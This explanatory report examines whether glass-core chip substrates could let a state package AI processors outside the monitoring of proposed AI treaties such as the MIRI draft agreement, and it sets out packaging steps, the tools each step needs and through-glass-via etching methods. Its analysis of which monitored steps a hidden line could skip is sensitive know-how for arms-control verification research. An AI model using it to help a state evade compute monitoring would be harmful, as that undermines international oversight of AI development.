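# Glass-core chip substrates as a possible packaging route outside an AI treaty's monitoring

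## What is a glass core, and why would an AI treaty watch chip packaging?

A package substrate is the base that computer chips are mounted on, and the chips and base together are called a package. A glass-core substrate has a stiff middle layer made from a sheet of glass, instead of the usual resin reinforced with glass fibre. Intel, Samsung's components arm and Absolics, part of the Korean group SK, are developing glass cores for the very large packages that hold AI processors. As of August 2026, no commercial product contained one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Glass substrate roadmaps examined*.

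The technology matters for arms control because several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit the training of powerful AI systems. Most of these proposals rely on tracking AI chips from the production line onwards, and some would also control chipmaking equipment. A state might be able to package AI chips on an early glass-core line that this tracking misses. Glass could replace some of the packaging steps that inspectors would track, but the state would still need processors and memory.

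No AI treaty that monitors chip packaging is in force, and no published study seems to cover glass-core substrates as a packaging route outside such monitoring. Any answer is therefore an inference from packaging engineering, industry news and the arms-control literature.

### The parts of an AI chip package

TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes an Nvidia B200, a processor for AI work, that came out of a server. Its single package holds two processor dies and eight stacks of memory. A die is one piece of processed silicon, and these two do the computing. Each is nearly as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, roughly 860 square millimetres, which the industry calls a reticle. Nobody can print a much bigger die, so chip makers get more computing into one package by setting several dies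 side by side and wiring them together. This is the main reason packaging, the last step of chip making, is no longer cheap.

Stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit beside the processor dies. An AI processor spends much of its time fetching numbers, so the link to memory has to be very wide and very short. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest standard link as 2,048 bits wide per stack, double the previous generation. The B200 uses the previous generation, so its eight stacks need about 8,000 data lines, each only some millimetres long.

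A resin base cannot carry wiring that fine. The older solution is an interposer, a finely wired layer, usually silicon, between the dies and the substrate. The server-hardware site ServeTheHome explains that an interposer is in effect a simplified chip, so its wires can run much closer together than wires on a resin base. The newer solution is a bridge, a small piece of finely wired silicon placed only where two neighbouring dies connect. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, sells both under the name CoWoS. Nvidia first used the bridge version in the B200, and AMD has since moved to bridges too. Intel's bridge, EMIB, is embedded in the substrate itself, so it needs no interposer.

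The package substrate sits below all this. Its outer parts are build-up layers, thin sheets of insulating film and copper wiring on both faces of the core that spread the connections out. Intel engineer Srini Pietambaram calls the substrate a "space transformer" in Intel's *In Glass, a View to the Future of Powerful Chips*. Its wiring has to connect pads on a die that are microns across to contacts on a circuit board that are on the scale of millimetres. On Intel's Granite Rapids server processors, the bumps under the dies can be as little as 45 microns apart.

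The core is the thick middle layer that keeps the substrate flat. Metal-lined holes through it carry power up and signals both ways. For the last two decades the core has been a mixture of fibreglass and epoxy, which is cheap and familiar to every substrate maker. A glass-core substrate changes only this layer. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026), a survey of how power reaches AI chips, notes that the glass version still relies on metal in through-holes and on thin-film wiring above and below. The holes in glass are called through-glass vias (TGVs), and makers open them differently, commonly with a laser and an etching bath.

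Last come the solder balls on the underside, which join the package to the circuit board.

### Why makers want to replace the resin

Packages have grown quickly. According to slides from TechSearch International (2025), a packaging consultancy, AMD's MI300 measures 77.5 by 62.5 mm, and Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra was expected to need a substrate 100 mm square, about twice the area. 권 (2026) reported in the Korean outlet iNews24 (*인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*) that Intel has built a package 120 mm square with room for 20 bridges, compared with 12 in an 80 mm package. Intel's long-term target is 240 mm.

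Warpage, the bending of a chip package during assembly, is a small effect that becomes serious in large packages. Silicon, resin, glass and copper expand by different amounts when heated. Soldering joins the parts while they are hot, and the package bends as they shrink unequally on cooling. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) lists cracked dies, deformed substrates and misaligned connections as results of too much warpage. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Intel Sees Glass as a Vital Material*, adding holes to a soft core made of a fibreglass mixture also leads to warping, and some contacts then fail to touch.

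Glass helps because its makers can adjust how much it expands when heated. Tom's Hardware gives a range of roughly 3 to 10 parts per million per degree Celsius, against 2.6 for silicon. By a rough calculation, a silicon die 30 mm long shrinks by about 16 microns when it cools by 200 °C after soldering. The same length of glass shrinks by 18 microns at the bottom of the range and 60 at the top. If the two parts could shrink freely from a fixed center, each end of the die would be out of line with the glass by about one micron in the first case and 22 microns in the second. The tightest bumps that Intel had validated by mid-2026 were about 36 microns apart. Because solder keeps the parts from sliding past each other, the mismatch causes stress and bending instead.

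Most of the numbers in favour of glass come from Intel, which has an interest in the technology. When it announced its glass programme in September 2023, Intel claimed that glass has 50% less pattern distortion than resin, makes a tenfold increase in interconnect density possible, and allows very large packages with very high assembly yields. Flatness plausibly helps, because a lithography tool can print fine lines only on a surface that stays in focus, and each layer of wiring must line up with the one beneath it. But Intel had yet to make the product when it made these claims, and three years later Tom's Hardware found that the technical case still relied heavily on them. Tom's Hardware also reports that a tuned glass core cuts warpage by about half compared with a resin one, and that large dies can use more than 75% of a rectangular panel's surface, against about 50% of a round wafer's.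 The better use of area is an advantage over silicon interposers, which come from round wafers, but not over resin substrates, which already come in panels.

Halving the warpage still leaves a good deal of it, so Intel's view that glass "doesn't warp", relayed by Data Center Knowledge, is too strong. The glass-interposer paper puts the warpage of a glass interposer at ten times that of a silicon one, enough to make large glass interposers impractical without further measures. An interposer is thinner than a core and does a different job, so the figure doesn't apply directly to cores, but it does show that how well glass performs depends on the material it is compared with. Glass is an improvement on resin, but silicon is the best available match for a silicon chip.

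Engineers looked at glass years ago but set it aside as too expensive, according to the power-delivery survey. Interest has returned because AI packages have grown. TrendForce's *Glass Substrates Are Breaking Through the AI Chip Packaging Bottleneck* (2026) describes resin substrates as reaching their limits, with warpage during hot assembly reducing yield, the share of units that pass their tests. Resin is still usable, however. Intel's 120 mm package has gone into early production well ahead of its glass programme, which Tom's Hardware now places around 2030. A state that wanted to package AI chips today would have no technical need for glass, so its reason for choosing it would have to be that the tools attract less attention.

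### Why treaty proposals cover chip production

The case for monitoring AI chips is that training a frontier model takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them.

A few companies control key steps in making AI chips. TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add packaging to this list in *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of eight treaty proposals. They say that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need, and that no alternative matches its scale or yield. They conclude that inspectors could follow every new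 chip from fabrication to its data centre, and in the worst case could halt production.

Packaging is probably the weakest part of that reasoning. Ahmad and colleagues regard Intel's bridge technology as the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI packages, and expect Google's next AI processor to use it. According to 권, Intel plans volume production in 2027. Intel is a well-known company with factories that inspectors could visit, so its arrival by itself would add only a few sites to a monitoring scheme. But it shows that the packaging monopoly is weaker than those in lithography or memory. Intel has got most of the way to matching CoWoS in a few years, and no company has done anything similar to ASML.

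China is one exception to this concentration, with an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. The glass route matters most for a country in that position, because it might have its own dies and memory but be short of packaging.

Koopmanschap and Barten also show that the existing proposals treat production unevenly. Six of the eight would track chip production, three would send inspectors into fabs (the plants that make dies), and only two would put export controls on fab equipment.

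### Production monitoring in the MIRI draft

The most detailed of these texts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft agreement with articles, definitions and notes. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably destroy humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement.

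The draft limits training by counting arithmetic operations. Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and training with fewer than 10^22 would need neither. The upper limit is low by present standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. To enforce the limits, the draft would require every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years if they ran at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

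By the same arithmetic, a hidden packaging operation would need to supply about 390 H100s to cross the upper line in a month, or under 1,200 to repeat DeepSeek-V3 in a month. Both numbers are small next to the thousands of chips that frontier developers use and the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI counts worldwide, a figure that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Epoch could not trace several million of those to a particular company. A government that needed a few hundred processors might find it easier to withhold existing ones than to package new ones. For that reason, Scher and colleagues want existing chips located and moved into declared sites within 120 days. After that, new production would be the remaining source.

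Article VI would have the coalition's technical body track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. The body would monitor HBM and logic chip fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. If it could not monitor a plant, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible. The coalition could also cap yearly output to keep members from building up spare capacity and then leaving.

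The treaty would restrict AI chip manufacturing equipment more tightly than AI chips. Members could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but equipment sales would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Sales of either to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that equipment is treated more strictly because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many.

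Much then depends on the definition of equipment in Article II, which covers equipment "used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips" and names advanced-packaging tools among its examples. On its face, that could include a glass-core line making substrates for AI processors. This is less certain because the full list is left for an annex that does not yet exist, and neither the definition nor Article VI mentions making substrates, which is usually a separate business from the packaging that uses them. Article VI also lets members trade equipment for advanced non-AI chips among themselves. The same glass line could make substrates for an AI accelerator or an ordinary server processor, so a rule based on which chips the tools end up being used for will be hard to apply when the tools are sold.

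The finished product is easier to recognise because, as Scher and colleagues point out, current AI chips have unusually large HBM capacity and specialised arithmetic units. They suggest first monitoring HBM production, logic-die fabrication and the steps that follow, together with key inputs such as EUV machines. A glass core is used only after the first two of those checks.

### The idea of a tool registry

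No treaty limits AI training or monitors chip production in this way, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose a staged version that starts with confidence-building measures.

Such a treaty could cover equipment with a tool registry, a list of machines whose sale, location and use the parties report and inspectors check. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of where chips are. A tool registry would go further than Article VI, which requires the coalition to track and authorise transfers of equipment. Transfer controls apply when a machine changes hands, so they are less useful for machines that a country already owned when the treaty began or built for itself. A registry would cover both if the parties declared them honestly.

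Koopmanschap and Barten supply the argument for such a registry, though they do not propose one in detail. They judge that a secret fab cannot produce frontier AI chips today because the plant would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. As the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, smaller and cruder plants become enough, and they argue that tracking manufacturing equipment alongside chips would then strengthen the controls. Their reasoning concerns the fabs that make dies, so extending it to packaging is a further step. Anyone designing a registry that covered packaging would have to decide whether to list lasers that drill glass alongside machines that bond dies.

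## Which monitored packaging steps would glass replace, and which would remain?

A glass-drilling laser belongs on a registry only if glass lets a state skip a packaging step that inspectors would otherwise monitor. Whether it does depends on which part is made of glass, because "glass substrate" in the trade press can mean any of three parts, and each replaces something different.

SEMI's *Glass Core Substrate* (2026), a market report from the chip-equipment industry's trade association, distinguishes glass carriers, glass cores and glass interposers. A carrier is a temporary support that a plant builds fine wiring on and then detaches, so it doesn't reach the customer. Cores and interposers stay in the package. The core is inside the substrate, and the interposer is above the substrate, under the dies.

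News reports and investors often confuse glass interposers with glass cores. In *The Next AI Packaging Bottleneck*, the semiconductor research newsletter SEMIVISION (2026) reports that some investors expect TSMC to replace its silicon interposers with glass ones, while others expect glass cores to replace resin substrates as soon as TSMC starts packaging on panels. SEMIVISION thinks both groups are wrong. *TSMC Bets on Glass for CoWoS as Silicon-Mimicking Thermals Beat Organic Substrates* (Zafar, 2026) describes glass going into TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which a reader could easily take to mean a glass interposer, but the sample TSMC tested had a glass core.

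### Carriers and cores

Packaging plants already commonly use glass carriers. In fan-out packaging, a plant spreads the connections of several dies across thin layers of copper and polymer built on a temporary sheet of silicon or glass. The sheet bends less than a resin substrate, so the plant can print lines 2 microns wide with 2-micron gaps, according to *Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration* (van Eisden, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), a review by engineers on an IEEE packaging committee. Here the glass replaces at most a silicon carrier wafer, and the plant still needs its exposure tools, plating baths and die bonders.

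A glass core replaces more, but still only the resin core and the drilling of its holes. Mechanical drills cannot put those holes much closer together than about 100 microns. A laser and an etching bath can place them closer together in glass, and van Eisden and colleagues count the denser vertical connections among the material's main attractions. The glass sheet is typically 0.6 to 1 mm thick.

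Substrate makers laminate, drill and plate the build-up layers in much the same way on a glass core as on a resin one. Of the 20 steps in SEMI's flow chart for a glass-core substrate, only about the first six, from the bare sheet to the polishing of the filled holes, are specific to glass. Most of the rest resemble steps in making a resin-core substrate.

Using a glass core would mostly replace the drilling of resin cores, which is part of substrate making. The MIRI draft does not name substrate making among the steps it would monitor, and inspectors would have little reason to add resin-core drilling, since circuit-board factories everywhere do similar work.

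A glass core leaves the hardest wiring problem unsolved, which is connecting the processor to its memory. On today's resin-core substrates, lines are about 9 microns wide with 12-micron gaps, which gives roughly 48 lines per millimetre in one layer. A stack of HBM3E, the memory generation in current Nvidia processors, has a 1,024-bit interface, according to Siemens (2026), a supplier of chip-design software. If the stack is about 11 mm wide, it needs about 93 data lines per millimetre, which would fill two layers. HBM4 has twice as many data lines and needs four layers. These counts leave out the ground lines that keep signals from interfering with one another. The contacts under the memory are also too close together for ordinary substrate bumps.

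Finer wiring on a glass core could partly close the gap. Resin shifts slightly each time a plant heats it to cure a layer, while glass returns to its original size, so each new layer on glass lines up better with the last. Van Eisden and colleagues expect this to allow smaller features than a resin core can support. But the target in the industry roadmap they cite for panel-made substrates is 5-micron lines with 5-micron gaps, or about 100 lines per millimetre. At that density, a single layer could carry HBM3E's data lines but would have no room for ground lines. They rate glass above resin but below silicon for connection density. For now, a designer who puts HBM on a glass-core package still needs an interposer or a bridge.

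### Intel's glass core with silicon bridges

At the NEPCON Japan trade show on 22 January 2026, Intel displayed a glass-core package measuring 78 by 77 mm. Zuhair's *Intel Showcases Industry's First "Glass Core" Substrates With EMIB Advanced Packaging* describes the structure as "10-2-10", meaning ten wiring layers on top, a two-layer glass core, and ten more wiring layers underneath. The package contains two EMIB bridges. According to Tom's Hardware, each glass layer is about 800 microns thick, and the package carries around 1,716 square millimetres of silicon, which is about two full reticles and covers 29% of the package's area. The bumps were as close as 45 microns, according to TrendForce's *Intel's No SeWaRe Glass Substrates* (2026).

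Intel's use of bridges in its glass-core design suggests that glass cannot carry the dense links by itself. Intel may also have had a commercial reason to include them, because it sells bridges to outside customers and gains by showing that they work in glass. Still, Intel's design is the most advanced glass-core design that any company has shown in public, and it contains the same kind of silicon wiring as a resin package.

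The sample was also a modest test of the idea. Zuhair describes the bridges as connecting compute dies, and neither account mentions memory on the sample, but an accelerator like the B200 also needs dense links to its memory stacks. Intel's resin packages of about this size already have room for 12 bridges.

The bridge process changes only substrate manufacturing. In *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025), Intel explains that workers glue each bridge into a cavity in the substrate and then add film and copper over it, after which assembly follows the standard flow. Intel's engineers can also cut cavities for embedded devices directly into glass, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Packaging Technologies Redefine AI And HPC Scalability Limits At ECTC 2026*, so the same approach carries over to glass substrates.

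The bridges would still have to be made with chipmaking tools, because their lines are less than a micron wide. That is coarse for a modern processor, so an old chip plant could make them, but a circuit-board factory could not. The newest memory, HBM4, makes the job harder because its extra connections need more power close to the bridge. Intel's latest version, EMIB-T, delivers that power through holes in the bridge itself. According to SemiAnalysis, Intel claims that these holes cut the voltage lost on the way by 68 to 80%. Making the holes takes deep silicon etching, which a glass package might have seemed to avoid.

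### Glass interposers

A glass interposer would replace a part that treaty inspectors have better reason to watch. To make a silicon interposer, a plant etches deep holes into a wafer, lines them with an insulating oxide, deposits a thin metal seed, fills the holes with copper and polishes the surface flat. NCCAVS (2012), a set of slides from a chip-process users' group, outlines this sequence. The plant then adds the fine wiring layers. With glass, a laser and a chemical bath replace the plasma etcher, and the oxide lining can be left out because glass is already an insulator.

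The seed metal, copper, polishing and fine-line lithography all remain. Van Eisden and colleagues report that glass interposers are 100 to 300 microns thick, much thinner than cores, and that makers often produce them at wafer scale, on a carrier, with techniques common to silicon interposers. A silicon interposer line would therefore already have some of the machines. In most designs, the finished interposer still sits on a substrate with an ordinary resin core. A package can have a glass interposer without a glass core, or a glass core without a glass interposer.

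Sources disagree about whether glass interposers or glass cores are further along. Van Eisden and colleagues call the interposer more mature because its makers can reuse designs and processes from silicon wafers, whereas core makers have to handle thick glass in large panels. The market researcher DIGITIMES says no one has put glass interposers into mass production, which it attributes to immature through-glass vias. Ibiden, a leading Japanese substrate maker, does not expect the industry to overcome that problem before 2030. SEMIVISION likewise expects that TSMC will probably adopt glass for interposers last.

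The two views can be reconciled by considering interposer size. Laboratories can make good small, thin glass interposers because many of the methods used for silicon also work for them. Those methods help less with the very large interposers that AI processors need, and glass also conducts heat far worse than silicon. A state looking for a working process today would find neither kind in volume production.

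### TSMC's panels and the place of glass in them

Much of the confusion about glass comes from TSMC's next packaging platform, CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate). CoPoS makes interposers on square panels 310 mm on a side instead of round wafers 300 mm across. Ignoring margins and saw cuts, a panel fits nine interposers 100 mm on a side and a wafer fits four, because square interposers fill a square panel more completely. The panel has only about a third more area.

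According to SEMIVISION, TSMC would adopt glass in stages. Glass would first serve mainly as the carrier under the panel. Later, TSMC may use it as a structural core, and it might become the interposer for the very largest packages only after suppliers have matured. TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026) gives a similar order, with panels reaching volume production in 2028 and glass cores following after 2030. According to TrendForce's *SCHMID Flags TSMC Panel-Level Packaging Push* (2026), the German equipment supplier SCHMID says the use of glass in TSMC's platform is still under review.

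TSMC is working on glass cores at the same time. Zafar reports, citing supply-chain sources, that its discussions with Ibiden and with Innolux, a Taiwanese display maker, concern substrates for advanced versions of CoWoS. But Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, has said that CoWoS will remain the company's main technology for advanced AI chips. The first version of CoPoS keeps all the monitored steps and mostly changes the size and shape of the machines that perform them.

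### Step by step

The table compares the two permanent uses of glass with a conventional package that has a resin core and a silicon interposer or bridges. The equipment column lists typical machines and leaves out many smaller ones.

| Package step | Typical equipment | Does a glass core remove it? | Does a glass interposer remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking the dies inside HBM | Deep silicon etchers, wafer thinners, die bonders | No | No |
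| Making a silicon interposer | Deep silicon etchers, deposition and plating tools, polishers | No | Yes, though plating and polishing remain |
| Making silicon bridges | Chip lithography, copper wiring tools, sometimes deep etchers | No | Yes, if the glass carries wiring fine enough |
| Drilling and plating the resin core | Mechanical or laser drills, plating baths | Yes, but glass lasers, etching baths and new plating tools take over | No |
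| Adding build-up film to the substrate | Film laminators, laser drills, plating lines | No | No |
| Fine-line lithography | Resist coaters, exposure tools | No | No |
| Attaching the dies | Placement tools, heated bonders, ovens, epoxy dispensers | No | No |
| Final test | Electrical testers, handlers | No | No |

A glass line could do least to replace the step in the first row. An HBM3E stack contains 8 or 12 memory dies connected by copper-filled holes through the silicon, and it arrives at the packaging plant as a finished part. Any package that uses HBM therefore still requires deep silicon etching at the memory maker, even if the package has a glass interposer and a glass core.

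Die attachment would remain because the dies still have to be mounted on something. Intel (2026) describes the sequence at its New Mexico plant, where the line builds on silicon interposers. One tool places the small dies on a wafer, an oven bakes them into place, another machine fills the spaces under and around them with epoxy, and water-cooled blades cut the wafer into packages. A glass base would change the settings and handling, but the machines would still be needed. When the bumps are less than about 100 microns apart, van Eisden and colleagues recommend thermocompression bonding, in which a tool presses the die down while heating it. The bumps on Intel's glass sample were well within that range.

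A glass interposer would still need fine-line lithography, because the thousands of lines between processor and memory have to be printed whatever the material. They can be printed with a silicon plant's tools, which reach well below a micron, or with packaging tools, which print polymer wiring at about 2 microns. A registry that covered both kinds of exposure tool would catch a glass interposer production line even if it left out the lasers used on the glass.

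### What a state would gain over a resin core

If a government already had AI processor dies and memory and wanted to package them on a line unknown to inspectors, its main difficulty with the conventional route would be the large silicon interposer. It can already avoid using one in several ways that don't require glass.

Intel has made packages with bridges in resin-core substrates in high volume since 2017. A second option, the polymer interposer, contains no silicon. TSMC's *CoWoS* describes CoWoS-R, a version in volume production since 2023, whose interposer is copper wiring in a polymer. Its lines and gaps are 2 microns wide, which gives 250 lines per millimetre. TSMC makes every second line a ground, but one layer could still carry the data lines of an HBM3E stack, and two layers could carry those of an HBM4 stack.

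The third option changes the memory instead of the package. JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, has published SPHBM4, a specification that uses the same memory dies as HBM4 with a new chip at the bottom of the stack. That chip combines 2,048 data signals into 512 and runs each four times as fast. Across an 11 mm stack, 512 lines come to about 47 per millimetre, almost exactly what one layer of a current resin substrate can hold. Real designs would need more layers for grounds and clocks, but a good substrate maker can handle that. According to Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, the standard allows bumps more than 90 microns apart and connections up to 20 mm long, and so needs no interposer.

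SPHBM4 could help China in particular. Tom's Hardware says that Chinese packaging contractors offer nothing like CoWoS, and that assembly on resin substrates suits the country's existing industry better. Glass would not remove the two remaining obstacles. SPHBM4 still needs HBM4 memory dies, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT can barely produce the much older HBM2E. The new bottom chip is also hard to design to run at full speed.

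A glass core would add flatness to any of these, and SEMI expects that a thinner core would shorten the path that power takes to the dies. That would help a company planning the processors of 2030 more than a government that needs a few hundred processors of a current design. Silicon is another unconventional core material. Van Eisden and colleagues describe silicon-core substrates that began with panels from the solar-cell industry, and Mitsubishi Materials now offers large silicon panels for the purpose.

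The case for a glass interposer is somewhat better, but narrow. It would help a state that could not make silicon interposers or bridges, could not print 2-micron polymer wiring, and faced a registry that listed silicon etchers but not glass lasers. A state that could not print such wiring would struggle to make a glass interposer, which needs fine wiring too. A state that makes its own AI dies could probably make silicon interposers or bridges, since a plant that can fabricate a modern processor can etch holes in silicon and print wires a micron wide, and an older plant in the same country probably can as well. A state relying on stockpiled foreign dies might have no such plant, but it could still use polymer wiring or SPHBM4.

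A glass core could even make it harder for a state to avoid monitoring. Circuit-board makers all over the world use the drills and presses that make resin cores. Van Eisden and colleagues describe the tools for glass cores as poorly developed and say equipment vendors have concentrated on them only since about 2023.

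## How is a glass core made, and what equipment does each step need?

A glass core starts as a bare sheet, usually 510 by 515 mm and under 1.5 mm thick. A panel that size has room for 36 substrates like the one Intel showed in Japan in January 2026. A few hundred substrates, roughly the number that would matter under the MIRI draft's limits, would take about a dozen panels if none broke. A small line could therefore use slow machines, as long as they made good holes, because every later step depends on the holes.

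*The Role of LIDE Technology in Enhanced Glass Micro-Processing* (Noack, 2025), a set of slides for the German laser-machine maker LPKF, lists the usual steps in order. A laser marks the glass, and a bath etches the holes. The substrate manufacturer then coats the holes with a thin metal seed layer and plates them with copper. The build-up layers, electrical testing and cutting follow.

### Choosing and checking the glass

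*A Review of Non-Laser and Laser Machining for Through-Glass via Fabrication* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers mostly use existing display glass, such as Corning's Eagle XG, rather than glass designed for this use. This display glass contains almost no alkali metals, whose ions can drift through the material. Borosilicate glass, used in laboratory glassware, is easier to machine. Fused silica, which is nearly pure silicon dioxide, causes very little signal loss at high frequencies, but it is hard and slow to etch.

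The maker also has to choose how much the glass expands when heated. The choice is a compromise because the core sits between the silicon dies, which expand very little, and a circuit board, which expands by about 18 parts per million per degree Celsius. Noack gives about 7 as typical for a core and about 3 for an interposer. *A Review of Glass Substrate Technologies* (Nimbalkar, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which a package of 30 by 40 mm needed a value between 5 and 7.5, and larger packages had less room for error. Eagle XG, the easiest glass to buy, is at about 3, so it is not the best match for a core.

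Onto Innovation warns in *Rigorous Analysis of TGVs* (2025) that small flaws in the sheet get worse at each later step. Onto sells inspection machines, so it has a reason to stress this, but glass does crack from its flaws. *Comprehensive Process Control Solutions for Through Glass Vias* (Pau, 2025) describes scanners that use laser light to find particles, scratches and pits on the bare sheet. *Glass-Based Half-Mode SIW Bandpass Filter with Negative Coupling Structure* describes cleaning a quartz glass wafer before using the laser to make a radio filter, because contamination can leave holes too small or missing.

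### How laser-induced deep etching works

Most makers open the holes with laser-induced deep etching (LIDE), which LPKF brought to market. Glass is normally transparent to the laser's colour, but a pulse lasting some trillionths of a second is intense enough for the glass to absorb it. According to *Microfabrication of Paul wheel trap chip in fused silica* (2026), such pulses break bonds between silicon and oxygen and leave a fine, regular pattern of damage. The optics stretch the focus into a long line, so one pulse can mark the full thickness of the sheet. According to Noack, a single pulse can do this in glass up to 1 mm thick.

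The pulse leaves a mark less than a micron wide without removing any glass. Noack calls this mark a "chain of blisters" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Glass Substrates Gain Momentum*. The pulse must be strong enough to change the glass but not strong enough to crack it, and Zhang and colleagues treat staying between those two thresholds as the main protection against microcracks.

The panel then goes into hydrofluoric acid or a hot alkaline solution, either of which dissolves marked glass much faster than unmarked glass. The shape of the hole depends mainly on the ratio between those two speeds, called the selectivity, S. The liquid enters from both faces, so in a sheet of thickness t it has to travel t/2 along the mark from each side. Meanwhile it dissolves the walls sideways at 1/S of that speed. When the two fronts meet in the middle, the mouth of the hole is about t/S wide, so the hole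 is about S times as deep as it is wide. Longer etching widens the hole and lowers its depth-to-width ratio, so S is roughly the highest ratio that a given glass and bath can reach.

Noack gives a selectivity of about 100, which in an 800-micron core would allow a mouth only 8 microns wide. Yield Engineering Systems, which builds etching baths, gives 5, which would make the mouth 160 microns wide. Semiconductor Engineering also credits that company's process with aspect ratios of up to 20:1 in glass 200 microns thick. A selectivity of 5 could not produce holes that narrow, so the figure of 5 probably describes one set of conditions, not the best ones.

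The glass near the faces spends the longest time in the liquid, so the hole ends up shaped like an hourglass. Etching a hole 100 microns wide at the mouth also thins the sheet by about 50 microns on each face, so the maker has to start with thicker glass.

The choice of bath affects both safety and shape. Hydrofluoric acid is toxic, and Zhang and colleagues count the chemical plant and wastewater treatment among the method's drawbacks. The builders of the Paul wheel trap, a device for holding charged atoms, chose potassium hydroxide at 80 °C because it is less dangerous and much more selective. They used fused silica, in which other groups have measured selectivities above 1,000. The 200:1 ratio that Zhang and colleagues list for LIDE also comes from fused silica etched with potassium hydroxide, but it was measured in long, thin channels and is not realistic for a package core.

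LPKF's *LIDE® Technology* lists holes as narrow as 10 microns, with depth-to-width ratios up to 50:1 and positions accurate to 5 microns across a full panel. These are the seller's figures for unfilled holes. Most of the firms that Nimbalkar and colleagues survey quote ratios of about 10:1 or less. At 10:1, a core 800 microns thick has holes 80 microns wide.

The method was first promoted for its speed. Ostholt, Ambrosius and Kruger (2014), in *High speed through glass via manufacturing technology for interposer*, reported about 5,000 holes a second in glass up to 200 microns thick, and LPKF now claims more than that. If every substrate had a hole every 300 microns, a panel of 36 substrates would need about 2.4 million holes, which the laser could mark in eight minutes at 5,000 a second. The etching bath is slower. Yield Engineering Systems' machine holds 12 panels and etches up to 80 microns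 an hour. If that is the speed along the marks, an 800-micron core takes five hours. One laser could therefore supply several baths, and on a line making a dozen panels it would be idle nearly all the time.

### Other ways to make the holes

A line without a LIDE machine would have to use an older method. The figures below come from the review by Zhang and colleagues, except for LPKF's ratio for LIDE. The last column is a judgement about a line making a few hundred substrates with 800-micron-thick cores.

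| Method | Hole width (microns) | Depth-to-width ratio | Pace | Could it serve a small line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDE | 10–60 | Up to 50:1 claimed | Thousands of marks a second, then hours in a bath | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide laser drilling | Under 100 to 200 | About 5:1 | About 0.25 seconds a hole | Perhaps, if it controls cracking |
| Drilling with ultrashort pulses | Under 50 to 100 | About 8:1 | Hole by hole | Perhaps, with thinner cores |
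| Photosensitive glass | 30–200 | 7:1 to 35:1 | Many holes at once | Yes, if it can get the special glass |
| Plasma etching | 40–80 | Over 10:1 | About 0.6 microns a minute | Samples only |
| Electrochemical discharge | 200–580 | Under 5:1 | Slow | No |
| Sandblasting | Over 200 | Under 2:1 | Many holes at once | No |

A carbon dioxide laser drills holes by melting and boiling the glass away. At a quarter of a second per hole, one substrate with holes every 300 microns would take more than four hours, and a full panel about a week. A dozen panels would take about three months, so speed alone would not rule this method out. Hole quality is a bigger obstacle, because the holes taper, refrozen glass clings to the walls, and heat leaves stress that can crack the sheet later. Zhang and colleagues describe one group that considerably reduced cracking in 500-micron glass by heating it before and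 after drilling. At a depth-to-width ratio of 5:1, an 800-micron core would have holes 160 microns wide, which is narrower than many drilled holes in resin cores. A manufacturer that needed only a working core, without the dense vias that make glass attractive, might accept these holes.

Ultrashort laser pulses can also drill the glass directly. They vaporise it with so little heat that the damaged zone is under 5 microns wide, but drilling deep enough is difficult. A group at the University of Tokyo drilled 6-micron holes with a deep-ultraviolet laser, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that the deepest reached 260 microns, a third of the thickness of a typical core. Another type of laser opens a hole in 10 to 20 millionths of a second, but only in glass up to 100 microns thick.

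With photosensitive glass, ultraviolet light shines through a mask, an oven turns the exposed parts crystalline, and hydrofluoric acid dissolves those parts about 27 times faster than the rest. By the rule above, the best ratio should be about 27:1, which is within the range in the table. The method needs no ultrafast laser and suits small batches, but it works only with a few special glasses, and the oven step can warp the sheet.

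Plasma etching uses reactive gas and fast ions to cut straight, very smooth walls. Cutting through 800 microns would take about 22 hours, even if the etching did not slow down in deep holes. The process also requires a deep plasma etcher, the machine that switching to glass was supposed to make unnecessary.

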